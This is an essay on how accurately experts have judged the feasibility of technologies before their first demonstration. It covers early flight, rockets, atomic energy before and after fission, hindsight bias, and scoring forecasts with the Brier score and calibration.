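# How reliably experts have judged whether transformative technologies were feasible

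## What an expert claims in calling a technology possible or impossible

A feasibility judgment is an expert's statement, made before a technology has first worked, about whether people can make it work. Scientists and engineers have made such judgments about flying machines, atomic energy, space rockets, cloning and artificial intelligence (AI), and governments have based plans on them. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". According to a 1962 essay by the science writer Arthur C. Clarke, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), the Pentagon then all but abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years.

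Grading these judgments takes some care because "possible" and "impossible" can each mean several things, so an expert may be right in one sense and wrong in another.

### Four claims in one verdict

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb made four different claims about flying machines in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article published in September 1901. He accepted that a model bird no heavier than a real one, with wings moving in the same way, would fly, and he was willing to grant the "abstract possibility" of a flying machine. This is an in-principle claim, a claim about whether the laws of nature allow the technology. Birds were his existence proof, something in nature that already does what the technology is meant to do.

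Newcomb went on to argue that a machine able to carry a man would need "some new metal or some new force". This is a known-means claim, a claim about what people can do with the methods and materials they have. The metal would be a missing ingredient, meaning a discovery, material or measurement that a technology needs and nobody yet has. Newcomb also made a cautious timing claim, that he saw no reason to infer from the wonders of the nineteenth century that the twentieth would bring the airship. Finally, he made a hazard claim, that any breakdown in the air would be "necessarily fatal".

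His record on the four was uneven. The in-principle claim was right. The known-means claim was wrong, since the Wright brothers flew two years later with a petrol engine, wood and cloth. Newcomb returned to the hazard in October 1903, in an article that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) excerpts, and asked how a flyer held up only by speed could ever stop without wrecking the machine. Part of the answer was gliding, which Otto Lilienthal had practised in Germany in the 1890s. (Newcomb doubted as well that flying would beat the railway on speed or price. That is a judgment of usefulness, and a technology can fail it and still work.)

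Some things are impossible in principle. Newcomb's example was squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved nobody can do. But experts have sometimes presented a limit on their own chosen method as a limit set by nature. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton declared a shot at the Moon "basically impossible", though a Soviet probe hit it in 1959. He reasoned that a gram of matter moving fast enough to leave the Earth, at seven miles a second, carries 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine yields fewer than 1,500, so the explosive could not lift even itself. Both numbers were sound, but, as Clarke pointed out, the fuel does not have to leave the Earth, because it can burn low down and pass its energy to the payload. A tenfold shortfall therefore means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of fuel, and a good deal more once the tanks and motors are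 included.

In the early twentieth century, engineers who had studied rockets closely correctly judged that orbital flight was possible in principle but out of reach by known means. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), they understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength of a large aluminium structure, but nobody yet had the metalworking and engineering skill to build one.

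Sometimes the meaning of a claim changes with how a single sentence is reported. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association about energy from atoms. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote him as saying that anyone who thought we could use it "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was "talking moonshine". As a known-means claim this was correct. Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge were firing protons at lithium, but very few hit a nucleus, and accelerating them all took far more energy than the few hits released. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) gives two other versions. The Times kept the discussion of protons but not the qualifier about present means, and Nature's one-line summary left out both. Anyone who read only Nature's version would think Rutherford had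 ruled out power from atomic transmutation altogether, and in that sense the statement was wrong by December 1942, when a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction.

An expert's verdict can also depend on an unstated purpose. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told the House of Lords in May 1945 that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel and could carry almost nothing. His listeners concluded that it was impracticable. Clarke judged that conclusion true in the spring of 1945 and false by the summer because, although the arithmetic of rockets had not changed, a five-ton atomic bomb made a 200-ton rocket worth building.

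Bush's "impossible for many years" is a claim about timing, despite the word "impossible". The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental rocket in August 1957, nearly twelve years after his testimony. Nobody can say whether twelve years is "many", since Bush gave no figure. The damaging part of his testimony was the advice he drew from this claim, that "we can leave that out of our thinking", because a country that wanted such a rocket by 1957 had to start on it well before then.

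### First demonstration, and why judgments count only before it

A technology's first demonstration is the first time it did the disputed thing in public or on record, so the date depends on what the dispute was about. The Wrights' longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, enough to refute the claim that a man-carrying machine needed a new metal. Newcomb's most famous sentence was more guarded. As Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it, "no possible combination of known substances" and known machines could let men fly "long distances". The brothers refuted that claim in October 1905, when they flew 24 miles.

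Once a technology has been demonstrated, nobody needs an expert to say whether it can work. People can also no longer recall how open the question was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides it into distorted memory, a belief that the event was likely all along, and an inflated view of one's own ability to predict events. Clarke noticed distorted memory among opponents of space flight, who very quickly went from calling it impossible to claiming they had always said it could happen.

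*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) measured how being told an event's outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. For some students, the passage ended with a sentence giving one of the four as the true outcome. Students who did not see that sentence gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when it was reported as true, even if the report was false, and on average its odds roughly doubled. In a second experiment, students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending, but still overestimated what they would have known.

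Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful 2021 replication, with 608 participants, of a related 1977 experiment in which people judged how predictable the results of scientific studies had been. That task is closer to judging a technology. The mixed results leave the size of the bias uncertain, but the risk is reason enough to use only judgments that experts put on record before a technology was first demonstrated, not their later recollections.

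### How a judgment can turn out

A warning is a statement that a dangerous technology, or a harm from one, is plausible enough to prepare for. A dismissal is a confident statement that the technology or harm will not come, or will not come soon enough to matter. Comparing these statements with what later happened gives five possible outcomes.

| The expert's statement | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
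| Warning | The technology or harm came | Accurate warning |
| Warning | The predicted harm proved impossible or negligible | False alarm |
| Warning | People took precautions and the harm has not come | Undecided |
| Dismissal | The technology or harm did not come | Correct dismissal |
| Dismissal | The technology or harm came | Wrong dismissal |

The British chemist Frederick Soddy gave one false warning about atomic energy and one accurate one. In 1903, Badash and colleagues report, he described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that a suitable detonator might return to chaos. This cannot happen. By early 1916 he was writing that someone might learn to release the energy of radioactive matter in an instant, that a pound of it would equal 150 tons of dynamite, and that humanity had better learn to live without war. A newspaper in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported a 1933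 broadcast in which Rutherford correctly dismissed the idea of a world-destroying explosion. Richard Woolley, the British Astronomer Royal, wrongly dismissed space travel as "utter bilge" in 1956, the year before Sputnik.

People can easily mistake undecided cases for false alarms. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which keep cured meat free of botulism, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. American regulators made producers use less nitrite and add a blocking agent, and residual nitrite eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Nobody has observed what another few decades at the old levels would have done, but critics later called the episode an unfounded scare.

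Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They found only four real false alarms, among them the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled, so critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. The count of four is low partly because Hansen and Tickner included a case only if a government had regulated and later science gave high confidence that the risk was absent. They excluded the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism because no authority had restricted the vaccine, though large studies found no such link and it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense.

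Officials feared a swine flu pandemic because a new strain had appeared at an army base, but no pandemic followed. If they had thought the chance was one in ten, the lack of a pandemic would not show that they had misjudged it.

### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten comes about. The Brier score measures accuracy over a set of forecasts. For each one, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the mean of (*p* − *o*)², and lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the gaps for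 both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs to 2.)

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten technologies a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. If one arrives, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for that technology and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 for each of the other nine. The total is 0.90, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.09. If five arrive, the total is 5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01 = 4.10 and the score is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

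If a forecaster gives each of ten technologies a 10% chance and one arrives, that matches the forecast, so a critic who objects that this technology was given only 10% has not found an error. Five or more arrivals would be evidence that the 10% was too low, because if it were right and the technologies were independent, that many would arrive in only about one of 600 such sets. The evidence is weaker when technologies depend on the same missing ingredient, because they may then arrive together.

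Someone who dismissed all ten at 0% would score 0.10 if one arrived and 0.50 if five did. The 0.10 is so close to the careful forecaster's 0.09 that it takes many forecasts to tell the two people apart. Brier designed the score for weather forecasters, who make many forecasts, and wanted to discourage false certainty. In one series of 85 forecasts, rain fell only about half the time when forecasters had put its chance at 80% or more. Brier also recognized that good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. A forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone judge which days are more likely to be wet.

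This method doesn't work for most historical feasibility judgments, because experts seldom gave numbers and each technology arrives for the first time only once. Fischhoff used nuclear war as an example. If someone claims that the chance of one in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%, nobody can prove the figure wrong. For a single case, we can only examine the reasoning.

### Who counts as an expert

Rutherford was the researcher closest to the process in question. Such a researcher knows best what the available means can do, but not necessarily what someone else may discover next year. Badash and colleagues concluded that scientists have no more foresight than other people, only a head start from being near the tools. The closest researcher may also understate what is possible. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to delay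 a terrible weapon. But the physics of 1933 is enough to explain the moonshine remark without that motive.

Newcomb and Woolley were eminent astronomers judging engines, a neighboring field. J. W. Campbell of the University of Alberta was another. In 1941 he calculated that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was faultless, but he had assumed a wasteful path and an acceleration so low that the rocket burned most of its fuel fighting gravity. He could have corrected his error by reading a paper by the rocket builder Robert Goddard, which the Smithsonian Institution had published years before. Clarke chose these examples because the experts were wrong, so the examples cannot show how often such experts err.

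Practitioners like Goddard build the technology or try to. The engineer Octave Chanute's group spent seven or eight years on paper models, gliders carrying bricks instead of people, and kites. *Chanute Experiments* recounts that the group risked full-sized machines only after Lilienthal had shown that gliding was feasible. Practitioners learn early which obstacles can be overcome, but they also hope for success and have a financial stake in it. Trained forecasters may know little about the technology, but they have practice in stating probabilities and seeing how their forecasts score. The best of them, called superforecasters, have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments.

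Clarke's first law, as worded in *Arthur C Clarke’s three laws of forecasting*, is a shortcut for judging such claims: a "distinguished but elderly scientist" is almost certainly right in calling something possible and very probably wrong in calling it impossible. The law does not distinguish among the four claims, and Clarke himself showed its limits. Scientific American's *Sir Arthur C. Clarke* recalls that in 1999 Clarke was still urging the magazine's editors to take cold fusion seriously, a decade after most researchers had given it up.

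### The cases

Before 1939, experts judged atomic energy by the processes they already knew. From 1939 to 1942, judgments on the chain reaction and the bomb depended on estimates of a few decisive quantities. Newcomb and other critics of powered flight relied on scaling laws, which describe how weight and lift change with size. For mammalian cloning, cold fusion and fusion power, the evidence was a series of failed attempts. Physicists who asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and biologists who worried about recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), had to estimate a harm that nobody had seen. Predictions about chess, Go and other AI milestones rested on ideas of what each task requires. Since 2016, AI researchers and forecasters have given numbers and dates that others can score. Samples of forecasts that nobody picked for being wrong then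 give an accuracy rate. Comparing good judgments with bad ones shows which signals are informative, measured by how much more often a signal appears when a claim is true than when it is false. The AI warnings of 2026 are the last case, and the only one whose outcome is still unknown.

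## Reasoning from known processes: atomic energy before fission, 1903 to 1938

For 35 years before the discovery of nuclear fission, scientists knew that atoms held an enormous amount of energy but disagreed about whether anyone could get it out. They knew of no reaction that would do it, so they judged by the reactions they did know: radioactive decay and, from 1919, the changes caused by firing particles at atomic nuclei.

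### Energy that nobody could release faster

Discussion of atomic energy began in 1903, when Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. According to Badash and colleagues, newspapers soon claimed that the energy in one gram could lift 500 tons a mile. That was the right order of magnitude, but half the atoms in a sample of radium take about 1,600 years to decay, and nobody could speed up the decay. Rutherford wrote in his 1904 textbook that a small quantity of matter would yield an enormous amount of energy if people could ever control the rate at which radioactive atoms break up.

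In 1911 the chemist William Ramsay hoped for some kind of catalyst to speed up radioactive decay. Soddy explained in his early lectures that radium differs from a chemical explosive because the break-up of one radium atom does not set off another. In modern terms, decay is not a chain reaction, a point that became important thirty years later. In April 1914 Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that attempts to change the rate of decay had failed. H. G. Wells had just published *The World Set Free*, a novel with atomic bombs in it, and Rutherford thought the idea did "not at present seem at all promising".

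In the early 1920s scientists identified another possible source of energy. Francis Aston's measurements of atomic masses showed that four hydrogen atoms, at 1.008 units each, outweigh one helium atom by about 0.8%. By Einstein's E = mc², fusing the four into helium would release the difference as energy. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that this process keeps the stars hot. If he was right, the Sun was proof that it was physically possible. Aston calculated in 1922 that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back at full speed, but neither he nor Eddington could offer a way to fuse hydrogen on Earth.

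Rutherford also argued from nature, but reached the opposite conclusion. He told his friend Arthur Smithells not to be alarmed about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". His argument assumed that people would know if it had happened. In 1972 French scientists discovered that natural chain reactions had run in uranium ore at Oklo, in Gabon, almost two billion years ago.

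### Rutherford's energy balance

By the 1930s physicists could split nuclei with a machine and measure the results. In *The Transformation of Energy*, a lecture at Greenock in January 1936, Rutherford gave figures for the reaction his Cambridge colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had first produced in 1932.

When a proton enters a lithium nucleus of mass 7, the combined nucleus immediately breaks into two helium nuclei. The lithium and the proton have a total mass of 8.0224 units and the two helium nuclei 8.0043, so 0.0181 units of mass disappear. One unit is equivalent to 930 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The missing mass should therefore appear as about 17 MeV of kinetic energy, which is roughly what experimenters measured.

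A proton with as little as 20,000 electronvolts (0.02 MeV) can cause this reaction, which releases about 850 times that energy. But only about one proton in 100 million caused it, and the experimenter had to accelerate all the others too. The first row of the table follows from Rutherford's figures. The second combines his hit rate with 1 MeV protons, a calculation he did not make. It overstates the energy loss because, as he also pointed out, faster protons hit more often. The last row uses the hit rate in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, about one in a million.

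| Energy of each proton | Protons that succeed | Energy spent per success | Energy released | Output falls short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 MeV | 1 in 100 million | 2 million MeV | 17 MeV | about 120,000 times |
| 1 MeV | 1 in 100 million | 100 million MeV | 17 MeV | about 6 million times |
| 1 MeV | 1 in 1 million | 1 million MeV | 17 MeV | about 59,000 times |

The conclusion is the same in every row. To break even with 1 MeV protons, one in 17 would have to succeed.

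Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, a rival accelerator, was wrong to think in 1933 that the problem was "purely a matter of marksmanship". If it had been, better machines could have closed the gap. The main difficulty was that nearly all protons stop before they react, however well anyone aims them, because a nucleus is tiny and repels protons, and a proton moving through solid lithium loses its energy to the electrons around it. Backreaction compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at the CERN particle laboratory. Rutherford was right about this method, and later accelerators have not changed that.

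His calculation assumed that the experimenter must supply a fresh particle for every reaction. As Europhysics News (2011) pointed out, his verdict is true of a single reaction, but a chain reaction changes the situation. Rutherford partly anticipated this in 1936, when he told his audience that the neutron, which has no charge, was extraordinarily effective at transforming nuclei even at very low speeds. He said this opened "new possibilities" if someone could produce slow neutrons in quantity for little energy. Neutrons were still scarce and expensive then, because experimenters made them by firing charged particles at light elements or by using radium.

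### Narrow and broad versions of "moonshine"

Rutherford's September 1933 remark summarized this calculation. In the Times report that Backreaction reproduces, he granted that a single reaction might give much more energy than the proton supplied, but said that "on the average" nobody could expect to gain energy this way. The version that limits the claim to present means and present knowledge is narrower still.

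Other reports were much broader. Nature's unqualified one-line summary appeared in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), an article signed only A. F. that also called the neutron a very powerful weapon of research. Two days after the speech, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported that experiments "had proved to be moonshine" the hopes of releasing the atom's energy. This turned a judgment about one method into an experimental result about all methods. The Otago Daily Times' *Beliefs Shattered* (1933) ran the same sentence about moonshine and added that scientists would probably get some idea in a few years of what atoms are and how they work. If scientists did not yet know how atoms worked, the experiments could hardly have settled whether atomic energy could be released.

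Rutherford may have encouraged the broad reading himself. His biographer A. S. Eve reports that he told the same meeting that we cannot control atomic energy to any commercial value, and "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". This prediction had no end date, and it was wrong within a generation. But the Hokitika Guardian (1933) reported that, in a broadcast lecture that autumn, he saw little prospect of a new source of power "by these processes". He probably held both views. He could defend the narrow view, about those processes, with numbers. The broad one was a long-held opinion, since Time's *England's Intelligentsia* describes him dismissing the idea as early as 1923.

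Jenkin argues that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose. Part of his evidence, as Backreaction summarizes it, is that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to release that energy. Some other evidence supports this. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes Rutherford as fearing that people might release the energy before they had learned to live in peace, and at a public meeting in 1916 he said he hoped they would not. Around 1930, at a Royal Society social event, he suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that transmutation experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Hankey took this as a real intuition, but Badash and colleagues could not tell whether it was one or just idle talk.

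The Hankey conversation shows that Rutherford had not ruled out a weapon. It took place before James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, so it cannot show that Rutherford had a particular route in mind. He is also unlikely to have been hiding the promise of slow neutrons, since he described it in a public lecture in 1936 and let Nature print the lecture.

### What other scientists expected

Scientists disagreed throughout the period, and their eminence did not predict which side they took. Most of the judgments below come from Badash and colleagues, and the comparison with birds is from Atomic Archive.

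| Scientist | Judgment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Vernadsky, 1922 | Inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century | Science would inevitably provide it |
| J. B. S. Haldane, 1924 | Would come, but after travel to the Moon | Existing ways of bombarding nuclei were inadequate |
| Robert Millikan, after 1927 | No large release possible | Nearly all elements are already in their most stable state |
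| I. I. Rabi, 1933 | Agreed with Rutherford | The technical limits Rutherford had cited |
| H. H. Sheldon, 1933 | Not ruled out | New principles remained to be discovered |
| Albert Einstein, 1934 | Fruitless | Like shooting in the dark at scarce birds |
| Lev Landau, 1934 | Not with charged particles, but possible with neutrons on one condition | A neutron reaction would have to release more neutrons |
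| Frédéric Joliot-Curie, 1935 | Would come, as explosive chain reactions | Progress in building and breaking up elements |
| Niels Bohr, 1936 | Less and less likely | What experiments had shown about nuclear reactions |
| H. C. Dickinson, just before fission | "Possible, but unattainable practically" | Accelerators were too inefficient |

The optimists were right about the outcome, but they had little evidence for it. Vernadsky's forecast could not have been proved wrong before 2022. Soddy was convinced that people would learn to release the energy, but admitted in the same years that nobody knew how. Joliot-Curie came closest by naming a chain reaction, though he named no element that would sustain one and argued mainly from how fast the field had moved. Haldane expected the Moon landing to come before the reactor, but the reactor came in 1942 and the Moon landing in 1969.

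Millikan had the best data of the sceptics but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Aston's measurements of atomic mass showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and Millikan found this reassuring because those elements make up less than 1% of all matter. But 1% of the Earth's crust is a great deal of fuel, as Badash and colleagues remark, and Millikan had overlooked fusion. The heaviest elements later proved to be a source of power.

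Bohr extrapolated from the direction of research. In January 1936 he suggested that far more violent impacts than anyone could then produce might make a whole nucleus explode, but he did not expect this to give practical energy. The more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, he said, "the remoter this goal seems to become". New results had ruled out known methods, but they provided little evidence about a reaction nobody had found. Fission, the reaction that eventually worked, does not need a violent impact because a slow neutron can start it.

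Landau's answer was the most useful of the ten. When asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that with charged particles it seemed to be, but that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released secondary neutrons, "one is all set". He accepted Rutherford's reasoning for charged particles and named a discovery that would overturn its conclusion, which experimenters could look for. Rutherford's own condition in 1936 was similar but less exact. He asked for a way to produce neutrons using little energy, without suggesting that the reaction itself might supply them.

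### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin in the spring of 1933, was in London when he read a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech and began looking for a way around it. He had not yet worked in nuclear physics. According to Badash and colleagues, he first took Rutherford a scheme that used charged particles. Alpha particles (fast helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements, and each proton would then split a lithium nucleus into two new alpha particles. In principle, the number of alpha particles would double with every cycle. But if only one particle in a million succeeds at each step, it takes a trillion alpha particles to produce two new ones. Rutherford knew the success rates and was annoyed. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he had been thrown out of the office.

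Neutrons avoid this problem because nuclei do not repel them. By his later account, Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction that autumn while crossing a London street. If an element gives out two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, then in a lump large enough that few neutrons escape through the surface, one neutron leads to two, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter supplies only the first neutron, so Rutherford's energy balance no longer applies.

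Szilard filed his first patent application in the spring of 1934 and completed the specification for the chain reaction in April 1935. He had read Wells's novel and was afraid of bombs, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He was right about the general principle and the idea of a critical thickness, above which the material could explode, but the reactions he proposed were wrong.

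Szilard's main example used carbon and beryllium. A carbon nucleus would absorb a double neutron (two neutrons bound together) and release a single one. A beryllium nucleus would absorb the single neutron and release a double one, which would go back to the carbon. Each reaction would lead to exactly one more, so the chain could not grow. It also depended on the double neutron, which nobody had observed, and by 1935 Szilard was counting on a cluster of four neutrons as well.

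He also suggested that beryllium might release two ordinary neutrons for each one it absorbed. Such a chain could grow, but each reaction uses up 1.67 MeV instead of releasing energy, so the chain would die out. He made this mistake because the published tables gave the wrong mass for helium, which made it seem that beryllium should break apart and release energy.

One passage in Szilard's application of March 1934 was closer to the truth. It named uranium and thorium as elements in which ordinary neutrons might sustain a chain reaction, but the granted patent omits it. He chose these elements because both emit alpha particles. That shows their nuclei can release energy, but not that a neutron would split them or that more neutrons would come out.

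Szilard wanted to test all 92 elements and put the cost at £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money but failed. By the end of 1938 Szilard had ruled out indium, another element that had once looked promising, and he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Szilard received their paper a few weeks later, and on 26 January 1939 he cabled London to disregard his letter.

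Anyone reading Szilard's patent in 1935 would have had good reason to put it aside. He had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, he relied on particles that might not exist, and most of the document describes a machine for which he had no known fuel. His mention of uranium looks prophetic only to a reader who knows about fission. But the physicists he approached were mostly responding to the general idea, which was correct, and to a proposal for a fairly inexpensive search. That search would have included uranium, though nobody can say whether it would have revealed fission in 1935.

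Szilard's preparation gave him a head start. When he heard about fission, he knew at once that the important question was whether the splitting nucleus releases neutrons. Otto Frisch, who had worked out the physics of fission with his aunt Lise Meitner, did not think of a chain reaction until a colleague suggested it. Szilard was not quite alone, however. Landau had stated the same condition, and Badash and colleagues quote a notebook entry from 26 January 1939 by John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University. Dunning wrote that he had considered a self-perpetuating neutron reaction "since 1932-35" as a main hope for atomic energy. His group had detected fission the day before, so hindsight may have made his earlier idea seem clearer than it was.

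### Fission as the missing ingredient

Physicists had been causing fission since 1934 without recognizing it. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and found several new kinds of radioactivity. In the reactions physicists knew, a heavy nucleus moved only a place or two in the periodic table, so the natural interpretation was that uranium had turned into new, heavier elements. Over the next four years, chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen sources of radioactivity and attributed ten of them to elements heavier than uranium.

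At least one scientist suggested before 1938 that a heavy nucleus might split, although Badash and colleagues write that such speculation "seems to have been absent." In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi had not compared his product with all the known elements, and she suggested that the uranium nucleus might have broken into several large fragments. She was right, but she did not test the idea, calculate the energy or connect it with atomic power, and the leading groups did not pursue it. If they had, they could have worked out from Aston's masses that such a split would release energy.

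Experience with known reactions made even the discoverers of fission hesitate. Hahn and Strassmann were sure of their chemistry, but they called their result "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and said a series of coincidences might have misled them. When Robert Oppenheimer heard the news in Berkeley, he "proved" that fission was impossible, using the energy barrier that fragments must cross to leave a nucleus. Soon afterwards he saw the electrical pulses from splitting uranium, changed his mind, and within minutes suggested that the reaction should also release neutrons.

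The barrier argument had not accounted for the whole nucleus changing shape. Meitner and Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An extra neutron can set it wobbling until it stretches into a long shape with a narrow middle, and the electrical repulsion between the two ends then pulls it apart. The fragments fly off with about 200 MeV of energy, compared with a few MeV from ordinary radioactive decay.

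Optimists and sceptics both extrapolated from the same known reactions. Optimists saw how much energy radium held and assumed that someone would learn to release it faster, by a catalyst or some other means. Sceptics assumed that later methods would perform as badly as every known one. Neither group knew about fission, the reaction that decided the question. Anyone who said each year from 1903 that known reactions could not supply useful power would have been right until 1938, but that record gave no information about when somebody would find a reaction that could.

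This kind of reasoning can support a known-means claim very well, as Rutherford's numbers did. It gives little support to claims of "never" and not much more to claims of "soon". From January 1939 physicists had a reaction that might meet Landau's condition, and they next had to find out how many neutrons it released.

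## Estimating the decisive quantities: the chain reaction and the bomb, 1939 to 1942

Once physicists knew about fission, most remaining disputes depended on a few numbers that they could measure in a laboratory. Sceptics often changed their minds within weeks of a new measurement. Experts were much less reliable at estimating how large an industry a bomb would need, which no laboratory could check.

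### What had to be measured

A uranium nucleus that splits releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, but not all of them split another nucleus. Some escape through the surface of the material, and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. The chain reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs steadily if k is exactly 1, and grows if k is above 1. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, at least 40% of them must cause another fission for k to reach 1.

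If k is 2, fissions double with each generation, like the neutrons in Szilard's chain, and the 80th generation has 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. All the generations together come to 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions, nearly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Fast neutrons need about a hundred-millionth of a second per generation, so all this takes less than a millionth of a second. (Edward Teller, in *Szilárd working on a chain reaction*, put the number of steps at fifty, but fifty doublings would use up less than a millionth of a gram.)

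Natural uranium is mainly two isotopes, 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. In February 1939 Bohr argued on theoretical grounds that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and a year later Dunning's group confirmed it with a tiny sample that Alfred Nier had separated. Uranium-238 splits only if a neutron hits it with more than about 1 MeV of energy, and it absorbs many slower neutrons without splitting.

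This left two ways to get a chain reaction. One was to build a reactor, keeping the isotopes mixed and slowing the neutrons with a material such as graphite, because a slow neutron is several hundred times more likely than a fast one to split uranium-235. The other was to separate the uranium-235 and use fast neutrons, which could produce a bomb. Ord (2022) explains in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that slow neutrons would not work in a bomb because the uranium would heat up and fly apart before much of it had split.

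A bomb also needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, at which k reaches 1. A lump of uranium-235 produces neutrons throughout its volume but loses them only through its surface, so a bigger lump keeps a larger share of them. An aircraft could carry the bomb if the critical mass was a few kilograms, but nobody would ever separate enough uranium-235 if it was many tons.

### Fermi's "remote possibility"

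By February 1939 Oppenheimer, who had "proved" fission impossible and reversed himself within hours, was writing that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride (a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen) might well "blow itself to hell". Teller recalled that at the end of January nobody yet knew whether fission released any neutrons. Szilard had reason to expect them, because heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than lighter ones, so the two fragments of a uranium nucleus start with too many and should shed some.

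Fermi, by then at Columbia University, had thought of this independently. A colleague recalled, in an account published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, that Fermi was explaining the principle of a chain reaction soon after he heard about fission.

The best-known story about Fermi's doubts comes from Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968). Around the start of February, Szilard asked I. I. Rabi to tell Fermi that fission very likely released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists should keep the subject secret. Rabi came back with Fermi's answer, "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask what Fermi meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that such a chance was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and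 that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

Szilard recorded this story on tape around 1960, some 21 years later, and he had taken a side in the argument, so the exact words may be his own.

Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium possible but unlikely, and gave a rough figure of 10% before anyone had looked for the neutrons it would need. Some later writers subtract that figure from 100 and report that he was 90% confident a chain reaction was impossible, which makes a rough estimate sound like a firm dismissal. Badash and colleagues take his "Nuts!" as a reply to the proposal for secrecy, so it may not have been a judgment about the physics.

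The web essay *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* merges two events that were more than five years apart. It describes Szilard thinking of a chain reaction in 1933 and taking the idea to Rabi, who takes it to Fermi, but it omits the discovery of fission in between. The essay then asks what physical argument Fermi could have had for doubting the idea. There were two obvious grounds for doubt in early 1939: nobody had counted the neutrons released by fission, and more than 99% of natural uranium was an isotope that would absorb many of them.

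Ten per cent was probably too low as the chance that neutrons would be released at all, given Szilard's argument about the fragments. It is easier to defend as the chance of a chain reaction in natural uranium, because even the best arrangement of uranium and graphite turned out to give a k of only about 1.1. A slightly smaller yield of neutrons would have ruled that arrangement out.

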